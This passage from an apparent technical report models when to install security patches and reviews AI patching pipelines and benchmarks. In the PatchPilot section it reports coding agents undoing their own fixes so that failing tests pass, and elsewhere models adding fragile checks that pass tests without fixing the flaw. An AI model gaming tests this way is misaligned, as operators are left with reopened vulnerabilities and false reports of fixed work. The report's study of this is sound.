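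Warner himself called his assessment preliminary and named no affected systems, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). The NSA publicly mentioned only a temporary loss of service during scheduled maintenance and said its critical missions had continued. JPMorgan Chase attributed its trouble to a bug in its internal hardware systems (Free Press Journal, *JPMorgan Chase 'Resolves' Technical Outage That Delayed Customer Transactions*, 2026). These statements are compatible with the Sun's report, since maintenance can include patching and a patch can contain a bug, but they don't confirm it.

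Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told House lawmakers that the outages were separate, came from "maintenance and technical changes" and were not a coordinated attack (ABC News, *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, 2026). In the same article, Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything". Both remarks seem fair. Nobody has publicly said which patch failed at a bank or at the NSA, which vulnerability it was meant to fix, or how much it had been tested. When Hanson reviewed the outages in November, no federal agency had published an account that examined them together, and the federal board for reviewing major cyber incidents had been without members since January 2025.

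The outages therefore aren't enough to estimate p. That would require knowing how many patches caused trouble and how many were installed without incident, and neither number is public. Bank of America alone had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, Forlini notes, so the number of uneventful patches may be very large.

### Bad practice or the price of repair

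Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the outages were a "failure of implementation". He argued that an AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees only a recommendation. Yuval Itzchakov of A Security said in a Reuters story in The Straits Times that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without a full cycle of tests, and change components that everything else depends on.

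Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance disagrees with Shah. He accepts that staff are installing so many fixes that some will break things, but sees this as a phase companies have to go through. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as developers repair the underlying software. He compares the situation to a cracked bridge, which engineers must close for repairs because a collapse would be worse.

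The bridge comparison suits a planned interruption better than a patch fault. Engineers choose when to close a bridge and signpost a diversion, whereas bank customers on 16 November had no warning. Steinhauer is right that some faults are worth risking when attackers would otherwise get in first, though nobody knows how many attacks, if any, the November patches prevented. But an operator that rushes every patch accepts the extra risk of faults mostly for flaws that nobody is attacking. It would do better to skip tests only for the few flaws with a high hazard.

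### What an hour of downtime costs

To compare the cost of a patch with that of an intrusion, an agent needs to know what a minute of downtime costs. Consultants often repeat a figure of $5,600, which comes from *The Cost of Downtime*, a 2014 blog post by Andrew Lerner of the research firm Gartner. Lerner took the figure from industry surveys and warned that costs vary widely. At that rate, a five-minute restart of a hospital's room-booking system would cost $28,000, which is implausibly high.

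Survey averages mislead partly because a few very large losses dominate them. If nine companies lose $10,000 an hour and a tenth loses $5 million, the average is $509,000, which is far from what any of them loses. Respondents are also more likely to remember a bad outage than a quiet restart at night, so the average mostly reflects unplanned failures. Quoting a cost per minute also means assuming that every minute of downtime costs the same.

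The first hour of an outage may do almost no harm if it affects an internal tool, because staff can do something else and catch up later. A bank can also recover much of its delayed business, since most customers will pay that evening instead. It loses more if the outage runs past a settlement deadline or falls on a payday. A bottleneck at one bank also delays payments at its partners, because banks constantly process transactions with one another, as KIRO 7 explains in *Glitch at JPMorgan Chase ripples across U.S. banking industry* (2026).

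A hospital can work on paper for a while, but after a few hours test results pile up, ambulances go elsewhere and each further hour does more harm than the last. Money is a poor measure of this harm. The £5.9 million of activity that English hospitals lost to WannaCry does not include the effect of delayed cancer appointments on patients.

In an industrial plant, the harm from an interruption may depend far more on when it happens than on how long it lasts. If a controller restarts in two minutes but the furnace it controls takes a day to return to temperature, the plant loses a day's production, and a stop at the wrong moment could injure someone. During the annual maintenance shutdown, the same restart disrupts nothing.

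An agent needs a curve for each service showing the losses after five minutes, an hour and a day of downtime, and how they change with the time of day and the date. The people who run the service can usually sketch one in an afternoon, and their rough figures are better than a precise average from other companies.

### What an agent needs to know about dependencies

To use a service's cost curve, the agent needs to know which services each machine supports. A server with an unremarkable name may check passwords for an entire hospital. The agent can find many of these dependencies by recording which machines exchange traffic, but two weeks of records may miss a payroll job that runs on the last day of the month or a standby connection used only in an emergency.

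The agent also has to know how much spare capacity is left. When 14% of a service's servers are offline, the others must each carry about 16% more work, because 1 / 0.86 is about 1.16. Servers that were running at 80% of their limit would then run at about 93%. Taking one more server offline for a patch might not affect users on a quiet night, but it might bring down the service during a surge. The effect of a restart therefore depends on traffic and on what else is offline.

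Backups need the same scrutiny. In the air traffic failure, the flood of signals travelled over the backup line. A standby machine with the same software and the same new patch gives little protection against a correlated fault, and a data backup is of limited use if the only person who can restore it is on holiday. The agent should have a record of how staff would repair each machine if it lost its network connection, since the repair method largely determines R.

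Some dependencies are between people. Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022), in *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, studied 132 delayed patching tasks at an Australian state health agency and the company that patched its 1,500 servers. Coordination was the most prominent cause of delay, and most of the delays occurred at the installation stage. One browser upgrade that was planned to take a week took 11 months, partly because the teams had to wait for one team to approve a quote. The coordination meetings brought together the teams responsible for medical records, pathology and the servers, who are the people most likely to know that a machine is needed on a particular night. An agent that took the delays as evidence of needless caution and skipped the meetings could miss that information.

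## Calculating when to patch

The best delay before installing a patch is the one that makes the combined expected loss from attacks and patch faults smallest. To add the two risks together, the agent needs both in the same unit, here dollars. D and R, which stood for minutes in the formula for lost service, therefore now stand for money, and they swap roles:

- T is the number of days between the patch's release and its installation.
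- λ is the exploitation hazard per day, for the moment a constant.
- L is the loss from an intrusion, including the cost of cleaning up and patching afterwards.
- p(T) is the chance that a patch installed T days after release turns out to be faulty.
- D is the loss from such a fault.
- R is the cost of the planned interruption.

The chance that no attack succeeds before day T is S = e^(−λT). The expected cost of waiting until then is

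C(T) = L(1 − S) + S(p(T)D + R)

With probability 1 − S, an attacker gets in during the wait and the operator loses L. Otherwise the operator bears the interruption and the risk of a fault.

To find the cheapest day, differentiate C with respect to T. S shrinks at a rate of λS per day, and p changes at a rate p′, which is negative while the patch risk is falling. This gives

C′(T) = S × [λ(L − pD − R) + p′D]

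The cost stops falling when the bracket reaches zero, so the best T satisfies

λ(L − pD − R) = −p′D

The left side is the expected daily loss from staying exposed, which is close to λL because an intrusion usually causes far greater losses than a patch. The right side is the daily drop in the expected loss from a patch fault. The agent should wait only while the right side is larger.

It follows that a high patch risk is not in itself a reason to wait. If a patch has a 10% chance of causing a fault and will still have a 10% chance next week, waiting gains nothing. (The agent may have a reason never to install it, for example if the operator will retire the machine on Friday.)

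### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose λ is 0.0005 a day, L is $2 million, D is $500,000 and R is small enough to ignore. Let p(t) = 0.05e^(−0.2t), so the chance of a fault is 5% on the day of release and falls by about 18% a day.

| Days waited | Expected loss from attack | Expected loss from patch fault | Total | Total if λ is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
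| 0 | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $13,700 | $16,700 | $43,300 |
| 8 | $8,000 | $5,000 | $13,000 | $83,300 |
| 14 | $14,000 | $1,500 | $15,500 | $136,600 |
| 21 | $20,900 | $400 | $21,300 | $199,700 |

Waiting costs about 0.0005 × $2 million = $1,000 a day. On the day of release, the expected loss from a fault is falling by 0.2 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $5,000 a day, so waiting is worthwhile. After about eight days, it is falling by only $1,000 a day, and the agent should then patch.

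At a hazard rate λ of 0.005 a day, waiting costs about $10,000 a day. The expected cost of a patch failure never falls by that much in a day, so the agent should patch at once. Waiting is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.0025 a day.

For any patch risk of the form p₀e^(−kt), the best delay is roughly

T = ln(k × p₀ × D / (λ × L)) / k

and a negative answer means patching at once. Doubling either the hazard or the loss from an intrusion shortens the delay by ln(2)/k, or three and a half days in this example.

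The best delay is longest at intermediate values of k, the speed at which faults come to light. If k were 1, most faults would appear within a day or two and the best delay would be about three days. If k were 0.04, half of the faults would still be undiscovered after 17 days, and the agent should patch almost immediately because it would learn too little by waiting. A wait of a week or more makes sense only for faults that other users tend to find within a week or two.

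The agent should keep recalculating the patch date as new information arrives after release. Suppose someone publishes a working exploit on day three and the agent raises λ to 0.002. Waiting now costs $4,000 a day, while the patch risk is falling by about $2,700 a day, so the agent should patch that day. If other users report crashes instead, p goes up, and the agent may do better to wait for a corrected version.

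### Waiting for a maintenance window

R drops out of the timing decision if it is small and the same every day. It matters when the interruption is cheaper at some times than others. If restarting now costs R₁ and restarting in a window w days away costs R₂, the agent should wait when, approximately,

(R₁ − R₂) + (p₁ − p₂)D > λ × w × L

where p₁ and p₂ are the patch risks now and in the window.

Suppose the patch in the example is eight days old on a Wednesday. A restart at noon that day would cost $6,000, and a restart in Sunday's maintenance window would cost $500. Waiting until Sunday saves $5,500 on the interruption and about $2,800 because the patch risk keeps falling. The four extra days of exposure cost about $4,000, so waiting is better.

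But the agent should also consider patching on Wednesday night. If a restart at 2 a.m. costs $1,500, waiting until Sunday saves only about $3,800 in all, slightly less than the cost of the exposure. With a hazard of 0.005, the same four days of exposure would cost nearly $40,000, far more than waiting could save.

### Ten days or thirty

The idea of an optimal delay before patching goes back at least to *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002). The paper plots the expected loss from a bad patch, which falls over time, against the expected loss from a break-in, which rises, and advises administrators to patch where the lines cross.

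They describe the crossing as the point of lowest total risk, but the total is lowest where one line falls as fast as the other rises, which isn't generally the same point. In the worked example, the lines cross after 6.6 days, and patching then costs only about $200 more than patching after the best delay. With the tenfold hazard, they cross after 1.8 days, and patching then costs about $35,000, compared with $25,000 for patching immediately. If the rising line starts at zero on the day of release, an agent that follows the crossing rule will always wait at least a little, even in an emergency.

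Their data came from 136 CVE entries dated 1999 to 2001. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. This probably overestimates p, because a vendor may revise a patch that never broke anything for most users. One Microsoft patch counted as bad for six months, although it conflicted only with a service pack released four months after it.

Beattie and colleagues plotted how long problems with faulty patches took to resolve, saw bends in the curve at 10 and 30 days, and recommended patching at one or the other. They based both figures on patch data alone, as they had no usable data on break-ins, and told administrators to estimate that risk for their own sites. The median problem took 17.5 days to come to light, so someone who patched on day 10 would still have installed at least half of the faulty patches. In the worked example, 10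 days happens to be close to the best delay, while waiting 30 days is worse than patching at once.

### Patching in batches

The timing rule treats each patch separately, but one restart can install several. Dey, Lahiri and Zhang (2015), in *Optimal Policies for Security Patch Management*, worked out how often to install a batch. Suppose that a patches arrive each day, each open flaw costs v a day in expected attack losses, and each round of patching costs K. In a cycle of X days, patches wait X/2 days on average, so the cost per day is

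K/X + a × v × X/2

The average daily cost is lowest when X = √(2K/(a × v)). If a patch arrives every five days (a = 0.2), v is $50 and K is $2,000, the best cycle is 20 days. If patches arrived four times as often, the best cycle would be 10 days, provided that the extra flaws were as dangerous as the rest. That may not be true at present, since the share of published flaws that attackers exploit has been falling.

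Dey and colleagues also compared a fixed schedule with three triggers for starting a patching round: a threshold on the number of waiting patches, on the severity of any single patch, or on the total severity of all waiting patches. Severity here means the expected loss per day, so it corresponds to λL, not to a CVSS score. The total-severity trigger is never worse than either of the other triggers. This makes sense because ten moderate flaws can carry as much expected loss per day as one serious flaw.

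A fixed schedule beats all three triggers if unplanned interruptions are expensive enough. With the numbers above, this happens when an unplanned interruption adds more than $1,000 to the $2,000 cost of each round. An operator can also combine a schedule with the severity limit, patching early if total severity reaches it. As unplanned interruptions become more expensive, the best combination relies more on the schedule.

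This model does not account for patch risk falling over time, so it is better for choosing how often to hold maintenance windows than for deciding whether to include a three-day-old patch in the next one. In *Security Patch Management*, Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang (2008) found that the combined loss to the vendor and its customer is lowest when the customer's update cycle matches the vendor's release cycle. If the vendor releases patches monthly, the operator could hold a monthly window about a week after each release, which would match the cycles and still leave time for faults to appear.

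### What the organisation values

In *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies* (2012), Ioannidis, Pym and Williams asked how the best delay before patching depends on an organisation's priorities. Their simulated managers have targets for confidentiality, availability and spending. The penalty for missing a target is the square of the gap, multiplied by a weight, so doubling the gap quadruples the penalty. Patches of random severity arrive at random times, and the managers choose a regular patching cycle and decide when to patch outside it.

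They simulated a year at a military organisation, which weights confidentiality more heavily than availability, and at a financial firm, which weights them equally. When a patch outside the cycle cost three times as much as a regular one, the longest waits were as follows.

| Organisation | Users' machines | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Military | 6 days | 12 hours |
| Financial | 10 days | 3.5 days |

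Both organisations patched the network faster because its flaws were rarer but more serious. The table shows that two organisations can face the same threats, calculate correctly and still choose different delays. It is not evidence about how long a real bank should wait, because the weights came from conversations with practitioners. An agent cannot infer its operator's preferred weights from attack data.

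### The race between patches and exploits

A constant λ leaves out the time attackers need to write an exploit. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) modelled patching and exploit writing for flaws that become public before a patch exists, about 22% of the total. They multiplied the share of systems still unpatched by the chance that somebody had written an exploit. In their baseline, half of systems install an available patch within about 100 days, and the exploitable share of systems peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

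The percentages include systems that attackers could have broken into but did not, so they cannot serve as hazard rates. Comparing possible improvements is more useful. Writing patches instantly would make little difference, because most of the delay comes from installing them. If attackers could write exploits instantly, every system would be exploitable at first, but installing patches five times as fast would still greatly shorten the exposure. Researchers have now used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure, so the case of instant exploits is the more relevant one for some flaws.

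When the hazard changes from day to day, S becomes e raised to the negative sum of the daily hazards, and the condition for the best T may hold on a day that isn't the best. Suppose λ is 0.003 for the first three days, while attackers rush to use a new exploit, and 0.0003 after that. With the other numbers unchanged, the condition holds on about day 11, but patching that day costs about $400 more than patching immediately. The agent should therefore calculate C(T) for every night when it could patch and compare the results.

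T is also a single moment in the formula, but a large organisation may take weeks to patch its last machine. Ioannidis and colleagues reproduce an account of patching in which organisations often consider the exposure over once about 95% of machines are patched, although one badly placed machine can still be a substantial risk. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recommends setting a target time for installing critical patches on all affected machines and measuring performance against it. Dissanayake and colleagues cite an industry report in which more than half of organisations could not patch critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours.

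### Evidence from real attacks

Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, studied 350 campaigns run from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. For five widely used Windows products, they checked which update habits would have left an organisation open to each campaign. Compared with updating immediately, waiting one month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months multiplied them by 9.1.

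The attack dates are accurate only to the month, so these results cannot be used to distinguish a delay of eight days from no delay. They also depend on the assumption that the update came first whenever an update and an attack fell in the same month. Under the opposite assumption, updating immediately was not much better than waiting a month.

Di Tizio and colleagues also found that organisations that updated only for published vulnerabilities, with the same delay, would face about the same risk as those that installed every new version, while needing only 12% of the updates. This is a good reason for a remediation agent to skip updates that fix no known flaw, since each update could introduce a fault. Massacci and Di Tizio (2023) go too far when they conclude, in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?*, that software updates are not the way to get more security,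 given how much a month's delay raised the odds in their own data. More than half of the campaigns used no software vulnerability, so no patching schedule would have stopped them.

### When everyone waits

The patch risk falls largely because other people install the patch and report what breaks. If all operators waited eight days, nobody would discover these faults in that time. Each operator would then install the patch at the original 5% risk, after accepting about $8,000 in expected attack losses without any benefit. Beattie and colleagues noticed this and joked in a footnote that they didn't expect everyone to listen to them. But if thousands of operators bought the same remediation agent with the same default delay, they would all wait the same length of time, even if they had never read the advice.

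Shared defaults of this kind already exist in tools that update software components. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains why its Dependabot tool now waits before proposing new versions, mainly to avoid releases that someone has slipped malicious code into. Willison's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026) notes that pnpm and Yarn also added a waiting period as a setting in September 2025. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*, a 12-hour wait would have protected users of the Axios package from its malicious versions, which were discovered in about three hours.

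If every operator waits to install a new version, the delay does less harm when the concern is malicious code, because researchers and automatic scanners can find that code without running the version in production. But if a patch conflicts with a hospital's old laboratory software, the fault may appear only when a hospital installs it. An operator can gather some evidence of such faults itself by patching a few unimportant machines first. Otherwise it depends on another organisation to install the patch first and bear the risk for everyone who waited.

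### Attackers who know the policy

An attacker who learns that a popular agent waits eight days to patch can concentrate attacks in the first week, which raises λ while the agent considers waiting safe. Datadog Security Labs warns that someone who plants malicious code in an update can keep it dormant until the usual waiting period is over.

Jiang, Oo and colleagues, in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules*, studied a related problem in a simulated game. Defenders with a limited patching budget commit to a rule, and an attacker who knows the rule decides which exploits are worth developing. The usual way to compare rules is to replay past attacks against each one, which assumes that attackers would have acted the same way under every rule. At one intermediate cost of developing exploits, patching flaws with known exploitation first did better in replay than patching in order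 of a published severity score, by 3.0% of the loss under existing practice. When the attacker could respond, patching by severity score was better by 4.7%.

A rule that relied only on predicted exploitation did worse. In replay, it beat the severity score at another intermediate cost, but after the attacker responded, it did 11.9% worse than the severity score and the predictions became less accurate. The costs in the game are invented, so Jiang and colleagues cannot say how often such reversals happen in practice. They are a greater concern for a vendor choosing a default for thousands of customers than for one hospital, whose policy an attacker has little reason to respond to.

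### Chains and very large losses

Attackers often need more than one flaw. Suppose that one flaw lets them run commands on a web server as an ordinary user, and another gives full control to anyone who can already run commands there. An agent that considers each flaw separately may decide that the first exposes little and that attackers can't reach the second. It may then leave both open for weeks, even though together they could give an attacker the patient database. The agent should estimate λ and L for the whole route, then patch whichever flaw is less disruptive to fix, because fixing either one blocks the route.

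L is hard to estimate for a different reason. As with the cost of downtime, a few very large losses can dominate the average. Suppose that 95% of intrusions cost $100,000 and 5% cost $38 million. The average is about $2 million, but an operator that has seen a dozen intrusions may well have seen only $100,000 ones. If it set L at $100,000, the agent would wait 23 days to patch instead of eight, and the true expected cost would rise from about $13,000 to $23,000.

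D has a long tail too, as the CrowdStrike outage showed. An agent that accounts for a catastrophic intrusion but assumes only a typical loss from a faulty patch will patch too early. An operator that could not survive the worst case may also want to weight it more heavily than its dollar value.

### Errors in the hazard

Underestimating the hazard tenfold costs more than overestimating it tenfold. If the agent uses 0.0005 when the true value is 0.005, it waits eight days and adds about $58,000 to the expected cost, whereas the opposite mistake makes it patch at once and adds about $12,000.

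An agent that is unsure of the hazard should therefore use the arithmetic mean of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, rather than the geometric mean. If 0.0005 and 0.005 are equally likely, the arithmetic mean is 0.00275, which is just above the cut-off for patching at once. With the geometric mean, 0.0016, the agent would wait about two days.

Much smaller errors can also reverse a decision. In the choice between Wednesday noon and Sunday, Sunday is better by about $300 at a hazard of 0.0010, but noon is better by about $500 at 0.0011. Ioannidis and colleagues found a similar jump in their simulation. The military organisation patched its network immediately until patching outside the regular cycle cost more than about three times the regular amount. The wait then jumped to about seven days, the longest the simulation allowed.

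For one machine, such a reversal does little harm, because the two options cost almost the same at the point where the decision flips. It is more serious when an agent uses one estimate of λ for 3,000 similar machines. A slightly higher score could then move patching for all of them from Sunday night to Wednesday noon, and a faulty patch would make them fail together during working hours. The agent should calculate the cost for the whole group before it changes the schedule.

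## What automated response tools can do besides patching at once

An agent with a good reason to delay a patch can often still reduce the exposure immediately. It might block the traffic an attack would use, switch off the vulnerable feature, or disconnect the machine from the network. It can also change how it installs the patch so that the restart disrupts fewer users or a faulty patch reaches fewer machines.

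A mitigation rarely removes the whole hazard, and it usually costs some service for as long as it stays in place. If it removes a share m of the hazard and costs c dollars a day, it is worth having when

m × λ × L > c

In the earlier worked example, waiting cost $1,000 a day, so a mitigation that stops 90% of attacks is worth up to $900 a day. With only $100 a day still at risk, the best delay before patching grows from eight days to about 20, and the total expected loss falls from $13,000 to about $2,500, plus the cost of the mitigation. These figures assume that the mitigation still stops 90% of attacks in the third week, when attackers have had time to look for a way around it.

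### Blocking, disabling and isolating

A blocking rule makes a firewall or gateway drop traffic that matches a pattern. Vendors often call a rule written for one vulnerability a virtual patch. Installing one doesn't require restarting the vulnerable machine, but the rule may also drop legitimate requests. If it drops 0.3% of them, users lose as much service each day as in a 4.3-minute outage, so during the second day the total loss exceeds that of a five-minute restart.

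The rule's protection depends on how well its pattern fits the attack. The Log4j flaw of 2021 let attackers take over a server by sending it a short piece of text that the server then logged. A rule that looks for "jndi:ldap" in that text misses an attack that uses "jndi:dns". A rule at the gateway also doesn't block attacks from inside the network.

Disabling the vulnerable feature can remove the exposure completely if attackers have no other way to reach the flawed code, but everyone who uses the feature loses it. Hospitals could have protected themselves from WannaCry by switching off SMBv1, an old version of Windows file sharing, but any scanner or printer that relied on it would have stopped sharing files. An agent needs a record of who uses a feature before switching it off.

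Features that nobody uses are a better target for removal. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites a study in which removing unneeded parts of an operating system's kernel cut its attack surface, the code an attacker can reach, by 50 to 85%. The risk of a successful attack may fall by much less, because attackers don't spread their efforts evenly over the code.

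Isolating a host removes nearly all its exposure to network attacks, but it also cuts off most of the services the host provides. If isolating the records server costs $20,000 a day and an intrusion costs $2 million, isolation is worthwhile only when the hazard is above 0.01 a day, which is 20 times the hazard in the worked example. Partial isolation, which lets the server connect only to the machines it needs, costs far less. Governments recommend isolating systems that cannot be patched, but Lbath and colleagues found no study that measured how well this works.

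### REFN

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REFN*, trained a language model to write blocking rules for disclosed vulnerabilities. They wanted to protect devices such as cameras and smart meters, which are often difficult to patch, by filtering traffic at the gateway that connects them to the internet. The system works in three steps:

1. Software agents collect a description of the flaw, the specification of the network protocol, and recordings of attacks and of ordinary traffic. Larger language models supply sample rules, some of them wrong.
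2. A small model, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters, studies the samples and then learns by reinforcement. It writes a rule, a gateway applies the rule to the recorded traffic, and the result determines the reward.
3. A validator tries variations on rules that are nearly right, such as a different port number, and discards those that fail.

The reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

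where precision is the share of blocked traffic that was malicious and recall is the share of malicious traffic that the rule blocked. A rule that blocks everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it scores badly. The formula therefore already contains a trade-off between service and security.

For comparison, ten administrators patched devices and wrote rules by hand, and the researchers tested nine commercial patching products.

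| Method | Mean time to protection | Total downtime for 100 devices | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual patching | 5 days 10 hours | 3 hours 23 minutes | 81.9% |
| Patch-management software | 4 days 22 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 91.0% |
| Rules written by hand | 3 days 7 hours | 17 minutes | 89.3% |
| REFN | 3.7 hours | 1 minute | 7.1% |

REFN wrongly blocked 0.3% of harmless samples. If that rate held for live requests, the daily cost would be the 4.3 minutes calculated above.

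Patching did so badly partly because some devices in the test had no compatible patch and others needed someone to plug in a cable. An operator whose servers accept ordinary patches would gain less from REFN than the table suggests. The headline claim of 21.1% higher accuracy, which compares REFN's 99.2% with another method's 81.9%, is also unhelpful. Most of the samples were harmless, so a third method scored 92.5% without blocking any attacks.

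A more serious limitation is that the laboratory test used 22 well-known families of attack, one dating from 2008, for which recordings already existed. There may be no recordings on the day a new flaw becomes public, and missing recordings or background information accounted for 69% of REFN's failures. Encrypted traffic accounted for another 19%. The design also assumes that attackers cannot compromise the gateway, which is optimistic given how often they target devices at the edge of networks. Training rules took 3.4 hours for one flaw and 11.8 hours for 22 together, so speed also depends on the workload. The results support using REFN only as Yu and colleagues propose, to protect systems until a patch is installed, not to replace patching.

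### Avoiding or spreading out the restart

Live patching typically works by redirecting calls from a faulty function in memory to a corrected one. It removes as much exposure as an ordinary patch without the planned interruption. For the single machine considered earlier, with a five-minute restart and a 2% chance of a four-hour repair, the expected loss falls from 9.8 minutes to 4.8. The agent then has no reason to wait for Sunday's maintenance window, though it may still be worth waiting for other users to find faults in the patch.

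Live patching suits small corrections. A fix that changes how a program arranges its data is much harder to apply while the program is using that data. The agent also has to install the ordinary patch on disk, or the vulnerability will return at the next restart.

When a fix does need a restart, an operator with several machines can restart them in turn while the others carry the work. Suppose a service has 20 servers, each running at 80% of its limit. Taking four offline would push the other 16 to their limit, so the agent should restart at most three at a time. If each restart takes five minutes, restarting all 20 takes 35 minutes, compared with 100 minutes one at a time. The old and new versions run side by side during that time, so they must be able to share a database and process each other's messages.

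Rolling restarts can make the planned interruption almost unnoticeable to users. They offer little protection against a faulty patch if the agent starts on the next machine as soon as the last one comes back up, because the whole service may have the patch within an hour.

### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, the agent patches a few machines, watches them for a set time and continues only if they stay healthy. Suppose an operator has 1,000 identical machines, and there is a 5% chance that a patch will crash every machine that installs it. Patching them all at once gives an expected 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 machine outages. If the agent instead patches 1% of the machines, or ten, and watches them for six hours, with a 90% chance of noticing a fault, the expected number is

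0.05 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 5.45

If a fault on all 1,000 machines would cost D = $500,000, and the loss is proportional to the number of machines affected, staging lowers the expected loss from $25,000 to about $2,700. That saves about $22,000, while the six extra hours of exposure cost about $250 at $1,000 a day.

A six-hour stage stops being worthwhile when waiting costs more than about $90,000 a day. At $100,000 a day, six hours of exposure cost about $25,000, which is more than the $22,000 the stage saves. Even then, the agent has better options than patching everything at once. A one-hour first stage that catches only half of the faults would save about $12,000 and cost about $4,000. A blocking rule that stops 90% of attacks would cut the cost of a six-hour stage to $2,500.

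Staging also changes when the agent should start patching. In the worked example, the agent waited eight days for other users to discover faults, at a total expected cost of $13,000. If it starts a staged rollout on the day of release, the expected cost is about $3,000. Because staging already limits the loss from a faulty patch, waiting the first day for other users' reports would save only about $545, less than the $1,000 it would cost. Starting on the day of release is best as long as the first stage catches more than about 81% of faults. If it catches half, the agent should wait between four and five days before starting. Operators who stage patches this way also generate the fault reports that other users wait for.

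The arithmetic depends on the machines being identical. If a fault affects only the 5% of machines with an unusual driver, ten machines chosen at random will include none of them 60% of the time. The agent would need 45 machines for a 90% chance of including at least one. It is more efficient to make up the first stage from one machine of each common configuration.

A crash can also be a false alarm. If 1% of healthy machines crash in any six-hour period, at least one of the ten will crash about 10% of the time even with a perfect patch. An agent that stops at the first crash will then hold back about one good patch in ten, leaving the flaw open while somebody investigates. It should compare crash rates on patched and unpatched machines over the same hours.

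If the patch proves faulty, the agent can roll back to the previous version. If this cut the repair time from four hours to ten minutes, the single machine's expected loss would fall from 9.8 minutes to 5.2. But rolling back reopens the vulnerability, so the agent should have a mitigation ready. Some changes, such as converting stored records to a new format, are also hard to reverse. An agent that can only roll back a machine by sending it a command couldn't have helped the machines that kept crashing in the CrowdStrike outage.

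### From a finding to a verified fix

Some companies have joined these steps into a pipeline. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes one it built after a security drive involving more than 250 people. Agents first compile an inventory of systems and their owners, then scan for flaws. They try to reproduce each suspected flaw in an isolated copy of the service, and succeeded for 19.5% of findings. They identified 37% of findings as duplicates. The agents then assign each confirmed flaw to a team, write a patch, and test it on a running copy of the service to check that the flaw is fixed and the service still behaves normally. People review consequential changes before deployment.

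OpenAI reports that it rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. This is encouraging, but it is the company's own figure and a lower bound on the fault rate, because it leaves out patches whose faults haven't appeared yet and patches that left part of the flaw open without anyone noticing. Follow-up checks also found fixes that had been merged but were not yet running everywhere. An agent that closes the ticket when a fix is merged would record machines still running the old code as safe.

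AI Engineer's *Giving a Patching Agent Production Access Without Giving It the Keys* (2026) describes a smaller system, PatchPilot, that the engineer Moritz Johner presented at a conference. An ordinary program scans the packaged software that customers receive, finds known vulnerabilities and locates the code that produced each package. A language-model agent makes the smallest change that should fix the vulnerability, rebuilds the package and scans it again. The ordinary program then submits the change for automated tests. If the tests fail, the agent gets the logs and tries again, up to a limit. A person decides whether to merge the result.

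Johner found that models tended to undo their own earlier changes to make failing tests pass. The tests then pass because the old code passed them, but the vulnerability comes back. PatchPilot now instructs the agent to preserve the fix. A more dependable safeguard is to include the vulnerability scan in the tests that must pass, so that the agent can't succeed by undoing the patch.

### How well language models write patches

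The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, tested whether AI systems could find and fix flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source software. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finalists' systems found 54 of them and correctly patched 43.

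Xu and colleagues then compared four ways of building a patching system on 19 of the competition's Java flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent from Anthropic, fixed 16. The best system designed specifically for patching, a team of agents running on GPT-5, fixed 13. The specialised systems were faster and used fewer tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. The three-flaw difference could easily be chance, and it may reflect the model as much as the design, since Claude Code normally runs on Anthropic's models. Still, the result suggests that an operator can try a general agent before building an elaborate patching system.

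Larger runs have followed. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a pipeline had validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and written patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it. At that price, writing a patch may soon cost many operators less than installing it and restarting their machines.

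Lbath and colleagues conclude that agents had patched real software without human intervention by October 2025. They judge that most patches from publicly available systems are correct, and that the best restricted systems have matched experts since about September 2026. The comparison with experts relies on OpenAI's rollback rate, so it has the same weaknesses as that figure. There is even less evidence on whether agents can check patches, and most of it comes from the companies that built the agents. On one benchmark, a language model judging fixes agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time.

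Mierczuk and colleagues are much more pessimistic. In their test of six flaws chosen for their difficulty, models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code or added fragile checks that passed the tests without removing the cause. They concluded that highly automated pipelines were more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. A company's pipeline also handles many easy flaws, so both findings could be right. An agent should therefore estimate the chance that a patch is faulty separately for simple and complex fixes, and rely on a low average fault rate only for the simple ones.

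### What the tests leave out

The usual benchmark runs the known exploit against the patched program and then the project's existing tests. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used 112 real bugs from 84 projects and added the tests that the original developers wrote alongside their own fixes. Those tests show how the corrected program should behave.

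| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes existing tests | Passes developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |
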